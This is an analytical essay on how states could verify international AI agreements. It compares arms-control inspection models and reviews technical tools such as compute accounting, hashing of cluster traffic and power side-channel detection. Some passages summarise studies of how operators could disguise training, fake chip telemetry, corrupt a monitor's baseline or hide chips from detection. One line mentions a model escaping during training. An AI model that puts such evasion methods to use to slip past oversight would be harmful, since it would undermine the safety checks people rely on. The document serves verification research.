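New York is building AI oversight that few governments could afford. Its economy is larger than most countries', yet its AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general added an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The state also plans a university centre with more than 80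 researchers to evaluate advanced models.

Trager and colleagues answer that the international organization could monitor companies for any state that asked. The state would still impose the penalties but would not have to build its own technical agency. This fits subsidiarity well, because the organization would take on the task only where a state could not do it and asked for help. Outside monitoring would also make the results more believable. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, since few people would trust a certificate from the building's owner.

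A strong regulator can be a worse problem if it serves the company it is supposed to supervise. Foreign aviation authorities relied heavily on the FAA when they approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA was experienced and well funded, so an audit of its laws and staffing would not have predicted this failure. An AI regulator would face even more pressure if its government saw the company it supervised as essential to national power.

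Other countries could ground the Boeing 737 MAX themselves. China did so on 11 March 2019, two days before the FAA, and European regulators carried out their own review before they let it fly again. Any government can likewise refuse to recognize another country's AI tests and keep a model tested there out of its market. However, a plane has to enter a country's airspace to do harm there, whereas a model that escapes during training, or that thieves copy from a badly protected data centre, can harm other countries even if its developer never sells it abroad.

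### Havens and government projects

Developers might also move to a country with lax rules. Shipping has had this problem for decades, because owners can register their vessels in countries such as Panama or Liberia, whatever their own nationality. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports and detaining unsafe ones. Trained AI models don't have to pass through a similar checkpoint, since developers can send them abroad over the internet.

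A haven would still need chips, electricity and customers. Certified states could refuse to supply the chips, and a developer that wanted to sell to large companies would lose a lot by moving somewhere uncertified. Havens are therefore manageable while frontier training needs tens of thousands of chips. They become much harder to manage if efficiency improves as fast as Ho suspects, because a small country could then do the same training with hardware it already had.

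The design is least useful when the government itself is the developer. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expect serious risks to appear first in private companies, and think civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones. Negotiating civilian rules first is sensible, but until military rules follow, states can avoid the standards by developing AI through their defence ministries.

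*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample. Governments often regulate these areas through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are secret or don't exist. States could cover some military computing by licensing every large commercial data centre regardless of its customers, because armed forces also rent computing power. Military data centres would still fall outside the law. Even if the law covered them, the regulator would have to stop a project that its own government had ordered, and a rival government would have no reason to believe that it had done so.

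## Can rivals inspect each other instead of admitting an international inspectorate?

A government that doubts a rival's regulator can ask to carry out its own inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this for their nuclear missiles, and their officers visited each other's bases without involving an international body. For civilian nuclear material and chemicals, most states instead admitted an international inspectorate.

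One detailed draft of an AI treaty borrows from both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs everywhere, and each would check compliance for itself.

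### How the superpowers checked each other

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, which reproduces the text, shows how closely the parts of the treaty's verification system depended on one another.

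It began with an exchange of data. Each side listed the locations and technical details of its missiles, launchers and bases, and updated the list every six months. Between updates, it had to notify the other side of certain changes, including the destruction of missiles at least 30 days ahead and a missile's move within 48 hours of its completion. Until it was destroyed, a missile could be only at a listed site or in transit between two of them. An American satellite photograph of a missile anywhere else was therefore evidence of a violation, so the United States didn't have to search the whole Soviet Union.

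Inspectors then checked whether the lists were accurate. After a first round of visits to the declared bases, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, without accusing the other of anything. American monitors also kept a permanent watch on the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams could weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants.

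Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them. For up to three years, either side could also be asked to open the roofs of shelters at bases for certain longer-range missiles, so that the other side's satellites could see inside. If the lists, photographs and inspections did not match, delegates from the two governments met in a Special Verification Commission. It had no judge, so disputes could be settled only if both sides agreed.

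The START treaties applied the same method to long-range nuclear weapons. New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for places that held only weapons not ready for use. The original START treaty of 1991 allowed 28, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that its inspectors had to cover 70 sites, compared with 35 under New START, and that one New START inspection could check what had previously taken two.

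The inspectors saw little beyond what they had to count. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the hosts could cover its warheads as long as the number remained visible. The negotiators specified the inspectors' equipment down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. This worked well for several years. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each country used all 18 of its inspections in 2011, and that the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by 2012.

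### Six years without inspections

In 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of Covid-19, and the inspections never resumed. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused an American visit that August. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear security.

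The treaty had no court to which the United States could appeal. The United States retaliated by withholding information, including the flight data from missile tests that the two sides had shared, as the U.S. State Department (2023) announced that June. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) then said that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance, and listed Russia's refusal to admit inspectors, convene the joint commission or send the required data. Russia did none of these things in response.

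In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, but without verification. The United States never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

The limits seem to have held up better than the inspections. An assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. Missile silos and submarines take years to build and are visible to satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes inspections as a way to confirm information the two sides had already exchanged, alongside what they knew from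 their own intelligence.

An AI agreement would have much less time to recover from a quarrel. In the earlier example, a training run at 10²⁶ FLOP took a little over three months, so six years without inspections would allow more than twenty consecutive runs. A dispute over Taiwan or trade could stop American and Chinese inspections as easily as the war in Ukraine stopped American and Russian ones.

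### What an international inspectorate does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements called safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every party without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors audit the accounts, measure and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved it. They aim to find out in time if a state diverts enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at eight kilograms of plutonium. Scher and colleagues count more than 700 declared facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in the system.

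A state under safeguards gives up some control of its territory but can reject individual inspectors. The agency's original system had a serious gap, because inspectors concentrated on declared material. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked its declared stocks, some of which were at a research centre the programme also used. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places, often on 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that can reveal traces of uranium years after it was handled.

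The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an even broader right of inspection. Its staff regularly visit declared chemical plants, and any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

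The accused state can still protect its secrets through managed access, which means negotiating what the inspectors see inside. Its staff may cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If the state keeps inspectors out of a room, it must try to answer the suspicion some other way. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them through the gate. Traces of chemical weapons may well survive that delay, but a company could delete a trained AI model in minutes.

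No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors found nothing, a guilty state would appear innocent, and it could demand an inspection in return. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under the convention but did not request an inspection. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the convention requires members to accept challenge inspections.

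The unused inspection right may still deter some violations, though nobody can tell how many. Under New START, by contrast, the United States and Russia each used every inspection they were allowed in the first year. Parties find it much easier to use a quota than to make a public accusation, so an AI agreement could give each party a set number of inspections.

### Brazil and Argentina's joint agency

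In 1991, Brazil and Argentina chose an arrangement between direct mutual inspection and an international inspectorate. Both had enriched uranium in secret under military rule, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. Their new civilian governments set up a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites, but they work for ABACC while doing so. Each country appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission.

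The two countries also signed an agreement with the IAEA, which inspects alongside ABACC and draws its own conclusions. So each neighbour has direct evidence about the other, and outsiders do not have to rely on either country's word. If one country seriously breaches the agreement between them, the other may suspend or end it.

Argentina and Brazil had already begun to trust each other before they agreed to mutual inspections. They had exchanged visits to their nuclear sites for several years, and neither had a bomb to give up. The United States and China would start with much more suspicion, and both already depend on AI. Even in the friendlier case, Brazil insisted on screens around its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when IAEA inspectors came to its Resende plant.

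### Which kind of inspector costs a state more?

| | Reciprocal inspection (INF, New START) | Joint agency (ABACC) | International inspectorate (IAEA, OPCW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Mostly declared sites, within a yearly quota | All declared nuclear sites, with the IAEA present too | Declared sites, and undeclared ones under some rules |
| Trust in findings | Strong for the inspecting state, weak for outsiders | Strong between the neighbours; the IAEA reassures others | Stronger among outsiders, though rivals may still want their own evidence |
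| Protection of secrets | A rival sees agreed objects, often under covers | A neighbour and the IAEA see them | Staff must keep them confidential, but may leak |
| Cost | Each side maintains its own teams | A small shared budget | A common budget; about €150 million a year for nuclear safeguards |
| Third states | No part unless they host the weapons | No part in ABACC itself | Nearly every state can join and help to govern the body |
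| After a violation | Talks, retaliation or withdrawal | Suspension or withdrawal | A vote by member states, then possible UN action |

The cost of inspection hardly matters for AI, since the IAEA's safeguards for the whole world cost far less each year than a single large AI data centre costs to build. Secrecy matters much more, and using international inspectors does not guarantee it. In January 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover on the UN's weapons inspection teams in Iraq. A Chinese company might therefore fear an international inspector almost as much as an American one, because it could not be sure which government the international inspector really worked for.

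Rivals may also want less access than they demand in public. During the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere on Soviet territory, then backed away from the proposal in 1987 as Moscow became more willing to accept it. American agencies and companies did not want Soviet officers inside their secret sites.

The best argument for outside inspectors is that an accuser may be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government said Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA told the Security Council it had found no evidence of this, and it was right. Its finding did not prevent the war, but it gave other governments an independent reason to doubt the accusation. Under a two-party AI treaty, if Washington accused a Chinese company of secret training and Beijing denied it, Brazil or Indonesia would have no independent finding to help them judge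 who was right.

Member states also decide how to respond to an inspectorate's findings, which makes the inspectorate weaker against great powers. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection requested by the IAEA. The agency reported the refusal to the Security Council, but North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 for using chemical weapons, a fairly mild penalty. The United States and China can both veto Security Council measures, so if an inspectorate found a violation by either, it could publish the finding, but the other parties would have to impose any penalty themselves.

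Inspections between two rivals can also require other countries' consent. Many INF missiles were based in West Germany, East Germany and other allied countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that only the two superpowers were legally responsible for carrying out the treaty, but inspectors needed permission from the governments that hosted the missiles. American companies similarly operate data centres in many countries, so Chinese inspectors might need a third government's permission to see them. States outside a two-party AI treaty could also train AI without inspection.

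### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues try to cover every country while leaving the United States and China in charge. Their draft creates an Executive Council with those two as its first members and requires consensus for all the council's positive decisions. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, collect declarations and coordinate inspections, and either country could veto its actions. The body's director could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

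The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the threshold in the earlier examples. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Developers would have to show the technical body their code and training data. Any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The parties would list these groups within 120 days and update the list every 90 days.

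Scher and colleagues cite the INF and START treaties, which made each side responsible for checking the other, as precedents for leaving verification to the parties. The United States and China would likewise run separate verification programmes, based partly on their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries all its information, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues say that this arrangement meets each side's need for assurance while "sacrificing the smallest amount of autonomy".

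Arms-control precedent supports only part of the MIRI draft's design. Soviet inspectors could count American missiles but had no authority over how the United States used the ones it was permitted. Under the draft, a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from starting a training run even if the run was within the treaty's limit. The draft would also allow continuous monitoring inside commercial data centres, whereas INF monitors stayed outside the factory gates.

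The low threshold explains much of this intrusion. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-class chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only three days for one of 10²⁴. A site with 1,000 chips could complete the smaller run in a month. Satellites are therefore a poor way to enforce the lower limit, so the draft requires nearly all AI chips to be in monitored buildings.

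A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could more closely resemble New START. The parties could list their largest data centres, give notice of big training runs and make a fixed number of visits each year. But this system would detect fewer dangerous models as developers learned to build them with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues propose slowing that progress by also banning some AI research, with researchers interviewed and foreign auditors placed inside some organizations. This would intrude much more on sovereignty.

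### Whose sovereignty does the draft respect?

The draft leaves the United States and China their formal authority at home but takes away much of their secrecy and control of territory. No outside body could overrule either of them, even on challenge inspections. These need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of its council.

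If the council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit the team within 24 hours, much faster than under the chemical treaty. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. These limits are reasonable protection against harassment, but the veto would make inspections least reliable against the two countries most able to break the agreement.

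Other states would have far less protection. For example, a Kenyan university would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model with slightly more than 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100s. Neither country would need Kenya's approval for anything. The council's members could also agree between themselves to amend the treaty for all parties. Other states could attend some discussions or recommend changes, and the council might later admit a few of them, but they would have no right to a vote.

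Even a country that left would remain constrained. It would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its larger groups of AI chips and the equipment for making more. If other states had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, the draft would allow them to sabotage or bomb its facilities as a last resort. The remaining parties would promise not to retaliate against such an attack if it was measured. The draft therefore takes more sovereignty from most countries than the imagined agency treaty in the first section, and gives the agency's role to two governments.

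Scher and colleagues argue that the small council reflects real power and can make decisions quickly. They acknowledge that their plan risks leaking secrets and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. They also outline gradual steps towards it. In an early step, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other where their data centres are and how much capacity they have, and give notice of major training runs. They would give up much less sovereignty this way, but without inspections neither side could confirm that the other's list was complete.

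### Is agreement between two enough?

A two-party system can start sooner than an international inspectorate. The INF Treaty entered into force less than six months after its signature, and inspections could begin 30 days later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years from its opening for signature to enter into force. Starting sooner is a serious advantage with AI, because many training runs could take place and hardware could spread during a slow negotiation. Two governments also have fewer interests to reconcile, and each is likely to trust its own inspectors more than an official it did not choose.

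Mutual inspection may suit Washington better than Beijing. China has usually preferred inspections under rules that apply to many states, and in February 2026 it again declined to join nuclear talks, as Liang reports. The MIRI draft would also contradict China's doctrine by letting two states decide for everyone else.

The two leaders might also be too lenient with each other. If both wanted to continue a profitable but dangerous kind of training, they could raise the limit together or ignore each other's violations, and other countries would bear part of the risk. A rival has reason to exaggerate its accusations, but it may also stay silent in exchange for a favour.

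The Brazilian-Argentine arrangement suggests a better design, which combines mutual and international inspection. American and Chinese teams could inspect each other's largest data centres under a yearly quota, while a small international staff accompanied them and reported its own findings to the other parties. The two powers would get evidence they trusted, and other states would have some protection against false accusations and private deals. Washington would have to accept an international body in its data centres, but that body would have no power to give orders. If the two powers stopped their inspections during a quarrel, the international staff might still continue, although either country could shut them out too.

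These inspectors could rely on counts for missiles, but not for AI chips. A warhead can be counted even under a cover, whereas 30,000 chips look much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To tell the difference, an inspector needs information about the work itself, which the owner wants to hide.

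## How could a state prove compliance without giving away its secrets?

A government that opens an AI data centre to inspectors risks giving away valuable secrets. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. The code contains training methods that rivals want, and some of the chips may be used for military work. Yet reading the code running on the chips is the surest way for an inspector to find out whether they are training a forbidden model.

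Two surveys cover ways around this problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list dozens of mechanisms and estimate how long each would take to develop. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sort the options into six layers: security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify an agreement alone if fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. States would need little preparation to start using the layers that rely on people, but the technical layers need much more research, and for now a determined state could probably get around them.

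The table combines the two surveys. The development times are Scher and Thiergart's.

| Tool | What it can show | What it exposes | Could states use it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and supply records | Who owns AI chips and where they are | The size and location of a country's computing capacity | Yes; a registry would take less than a year |
| Satellites and other remote sensing | Large data centres | Only what is visible from outside | Yes |
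| Inspection of declared sites | That the declared chips are present and stay there | The building, its hardware and its security | Yes for counting chips; up to two years for permanent monitoring of the gates |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Whether many chips are working on one job, or whether they ran only declared work | Traffic volumes, and in stronger versions the data itself | Simple limits within a year; full analysis remains unsolved |
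| Re-running declared work in a secure facility | That a job took place as described | Code, data and weights, but only to the facility | No; one to five years |
| Devices on or beside the chip | The chip's location, its total computation or the work itself | Little if the device is secure, possibly everything if it has a hidden flaw | No; two to five years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation, including a hidden site | Whatever the staff know | Yes, but their effectiveness is uncertain |

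Governments in a hurry could make up for missing technology by granting more access. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could read the code themselves, perhaps while living on site and having limited contact with their home country. A state that refused could instead shut its chips down completely, and inspectors could confirm this by checking that they drew no power. But that would stop all the permitted work, which may be worth billions.

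### Proving what the chips are not doing

A state can sometimes prove that its chips are not training a large model without revealing what they are doing instead. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, whereas a few dozen or a few hundred can answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but not the updates that chips share during ordinary training. Inspectors would check the network equipment and install cameras without seeing any code, so even a military data centre could take part.

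Limiting connection speeds is one of the few technical methods that states could introduce within a year. However, slow connections would also obstruct permitted work with images and video, and they may not stop training for long. Developers now have methods that often cut the communication needed for training by a factor of 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

An operator that needs fast connections could instead account for its chips' time. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 30,000 chips can perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the operator would have to show that at least 74% of this capacity went to permitted work, so that the remainder would be too small for a forbidden run. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, it would have to account for 99.7%. A lower threshold therefore requires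 more intrusive checks, even at known sites. The accounts will also never be exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart note that a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations might really have used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

### Repeating the work in a secure facility

The operator could support its accounts by keeping a log of every job, including the code, the data and regular copies of any model in training. The verifier would choose a short piece of a job, and a secure facility that both sides trusted would rerun it and report only whether the result matched the log. The facility could also test a model for dangerous abilities and release only the score.

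The weakness of this plan is the facility, which would handle some of each country's most valuable secrets. Each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the facility's hardware. Methods that would let an operator prove mathematically how it trained a model also need more research, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) removes one technical obstacle to checking compliance. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the same job can give slightly different answers each time. Auditors therefore had to accept approximate matches, which left room for cheating. Cankaya ran language models with ordinary software and found that repeated runs matched exactly if the hardware, software and number of simultaneous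 requests stayed the same. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

Cankaya also wrote a program that predicted the exact outputs of several types of Nvidia chip without using those chips. A verifier could therefore check declared work with a simple pass-or-fail test, without needing identical hardware. The experiments covered models answering questions, but an agreement on dangerous development would also need to check training.

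The operator must also be unable to rewrite the log once it knows which job the verifier has chosen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing this with a device that would sit on every data line into and out of a data centre and compute a hash of everything that passed. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could not work backwards from them to the data. It could later pick some of the hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to the secure facility.

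Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The operator could watch the line carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else reached the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their device would observe only what entered and left, not the computing itself, and inspectors would still have to make sure the building had no other connections.

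### How many checks are enough?

The verifier can repeat a random sample of jobs instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the logged work breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* records at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of the work breaks the rules, 100 checks have about a 63% chance of finding a violation, and 300 checks have about a 95% chance. The size of the log makes almost no difference, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one with the same share of violations.

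Rarer violations take more checks to detect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a verifier would need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total. In the data centre with 30,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take up about 26% of a year's computation. If every record covered the same amount of computation, ten checks would have a 95% chance of finding part of that run. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would need about 1,100 checks for the same chance.

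These figures assume that each check detects any violation in the record it examines. They also assume that the operator cannot predict or influence which records are chosen, a condition that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls critical for its system of random checks.

Above all, sampling can find violations only in work that the log covers. If the operator ran another 5,000 chips in an undeclared building, their work would not appear in the log, and the verifier could check every record and find them all correct without learning about the building.

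### Measuring a chip's power use

Researchers have also tested whether they can recognize training from outside a chip, which would help an inspector confirm that a declared site's log was complete. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips already produce, such as power and temperature, to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator's own software supplies those readings, so a dishonest operator could fake them.

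Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their system distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. They then disguised the training in four ways. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, even though it had not seen the one being tested. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, until an additional rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

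Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. The monitor learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so nobody had to anticipate how a violator might disguise training. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But if the operator corrupts the initial recording of permitted work that the monitor learns from, the monitor can miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

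These results are impressive, but the two tests with outside probes used a single chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. If each of 30,000 chips gave a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 3,400 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine signals from many chips. They would also need permanent access to the hardware. Even a power reading can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to reconstruct a neural network's design.

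One or two researchers carried out each of these power tests, and some people in the industry want governments to do much more. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Reuters reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *Import AI 467*, Clark counts about 1,337 signatories, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

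The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had gone further in June by calling for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Washington could fund verification research without giving up any sovereignty, because the funding would not commit the United States to any limit.

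### Hardware that reports and hardware that enforces

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would place a small security processor beside each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips it communicates with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes checks that run on site, so the details of the work never leave the building. After a false alarm, a developer might still have to reveal a secret job to prove that it broke no rules. The developer could instead try to reproduce the false alarm with a harmless job and show inspectors that job.

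*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. Under a verification-based agreement, the devices only report. A state could still order its chips to do anything, but the other parties would see the violation, or see that the reports had stopped, and could respond. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves would block forbidden work, which might include training a model above a compute threshold unless it had passed certain safety tests. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the parties, or a large majority of them.

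Hardware that enforces limits takes away a state's freedom to decide how to use machines on its own territory, as well as some of the secrecy it would lose with hardware that only reports. If a government gave six months' notice and left the treaty, it would be legally free to train any model it liked, but its chips would still block training the treaty had banned. It would need new chips without the device, which few countries could make. Aarne and Petrie see this as an advantage, because a state could leave only gradually and the others would have time to react. A government that accepts treaties because it can withdraw from them would see it as a drawback.

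Aarne and Petrie discuss a more far-reaching version, in which each group of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew the chips' operating licences. They expect states to use this power mainly as leverage in negotiations. But the United States would be letting China switch off systems that American companies and hospitals depend on, and China would be taking the same risk.

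Another argument is that enforcement would protect sovereignty, because a country falling behind in AI could get a lasting say over the rules that a stronger rival could not simply take back. Aarne and Petrie imagine states using such hardware to guarantee that their AI will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, although they admit this is speculative. A computer would also have to be able to apply the rules, but whether a calculation is dangerous often depends on what people do with the result.

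Either kind of agreement requires rivals to trust the same device. Each might suspect the other of building in a backdoor to control it or steal data. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a device for existing chips would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the same protections into new AI chips could take three to five years.

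*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building restraint into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. These agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. If a state could prove that its agents were built this way, other parties would have less need to monitor all the instructions it gave them. The state would still have to show that it had no other agents without the restriction, and the proposal would not prevent a dangerous training run because it concerns only how states use AI. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, which they think is probably feasible for current AI systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

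### Finding the sites that nobody declared

None of these devices helps with chips that the other parties don't know exist. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification that will fail first as training becomes cheaper. They find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Sites with 10,000 chips have large cooling systems that look out of place on a fairly small building, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

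That is a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But it assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried might be able to conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end would be difficult.

Tracking chips may be easier than searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. They expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but 3% of the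 million would be enough for the three-month run at 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier example.

Training the same model needs less computing power each year, so a project can fit into a smaller, less conspicuous building that is harder to find. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers can also spread training across many small sites, and that catching them would require chip registries, whistleblowers, challenge inspections and intelligence work together.

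People may therefore be the best source of information about a hidden project. An engineer can report a secret site of any size, and interviewers can notice when colleagues' accounts do not match. Baker and colleagues warn that the results depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A smaller site needs fewer staff, and a government that controls the press and the courts can frighten those who might talk. Foreign intelligence services can look for the site without the suspected state's permission, but other parties will find their evidence hard to check, so a government that learns of a secret training run from a spy may be unable to prove the violation to anyone else.

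## Does the threat of ending an agreement keep the parties in line?

Under enforcement by reciprocity, each party restrains itself because it expects the others to resume dangerous training if it cheats. A government that catches a rival training a forbidden model can stop complying even if it cannot prove the violation to anyone else. This enforcement is decentralised, meaning that the parties punish violations themselves. States give up very little sovereignty, because each government judges the evidence for itself and no court or agency can give it orders. The American and Soviet missile treaties relied on little else for enforcement.

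### What the law allows

The UN's convention on treaty law sets out when a state may stop complying with a treaty. Under article 60, a state commits a material breach if it rejects the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Training a model far above the agreed threshold would clearly be a material breach, but submitting a declaration a week late would not. If one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end all or part of the treaty.

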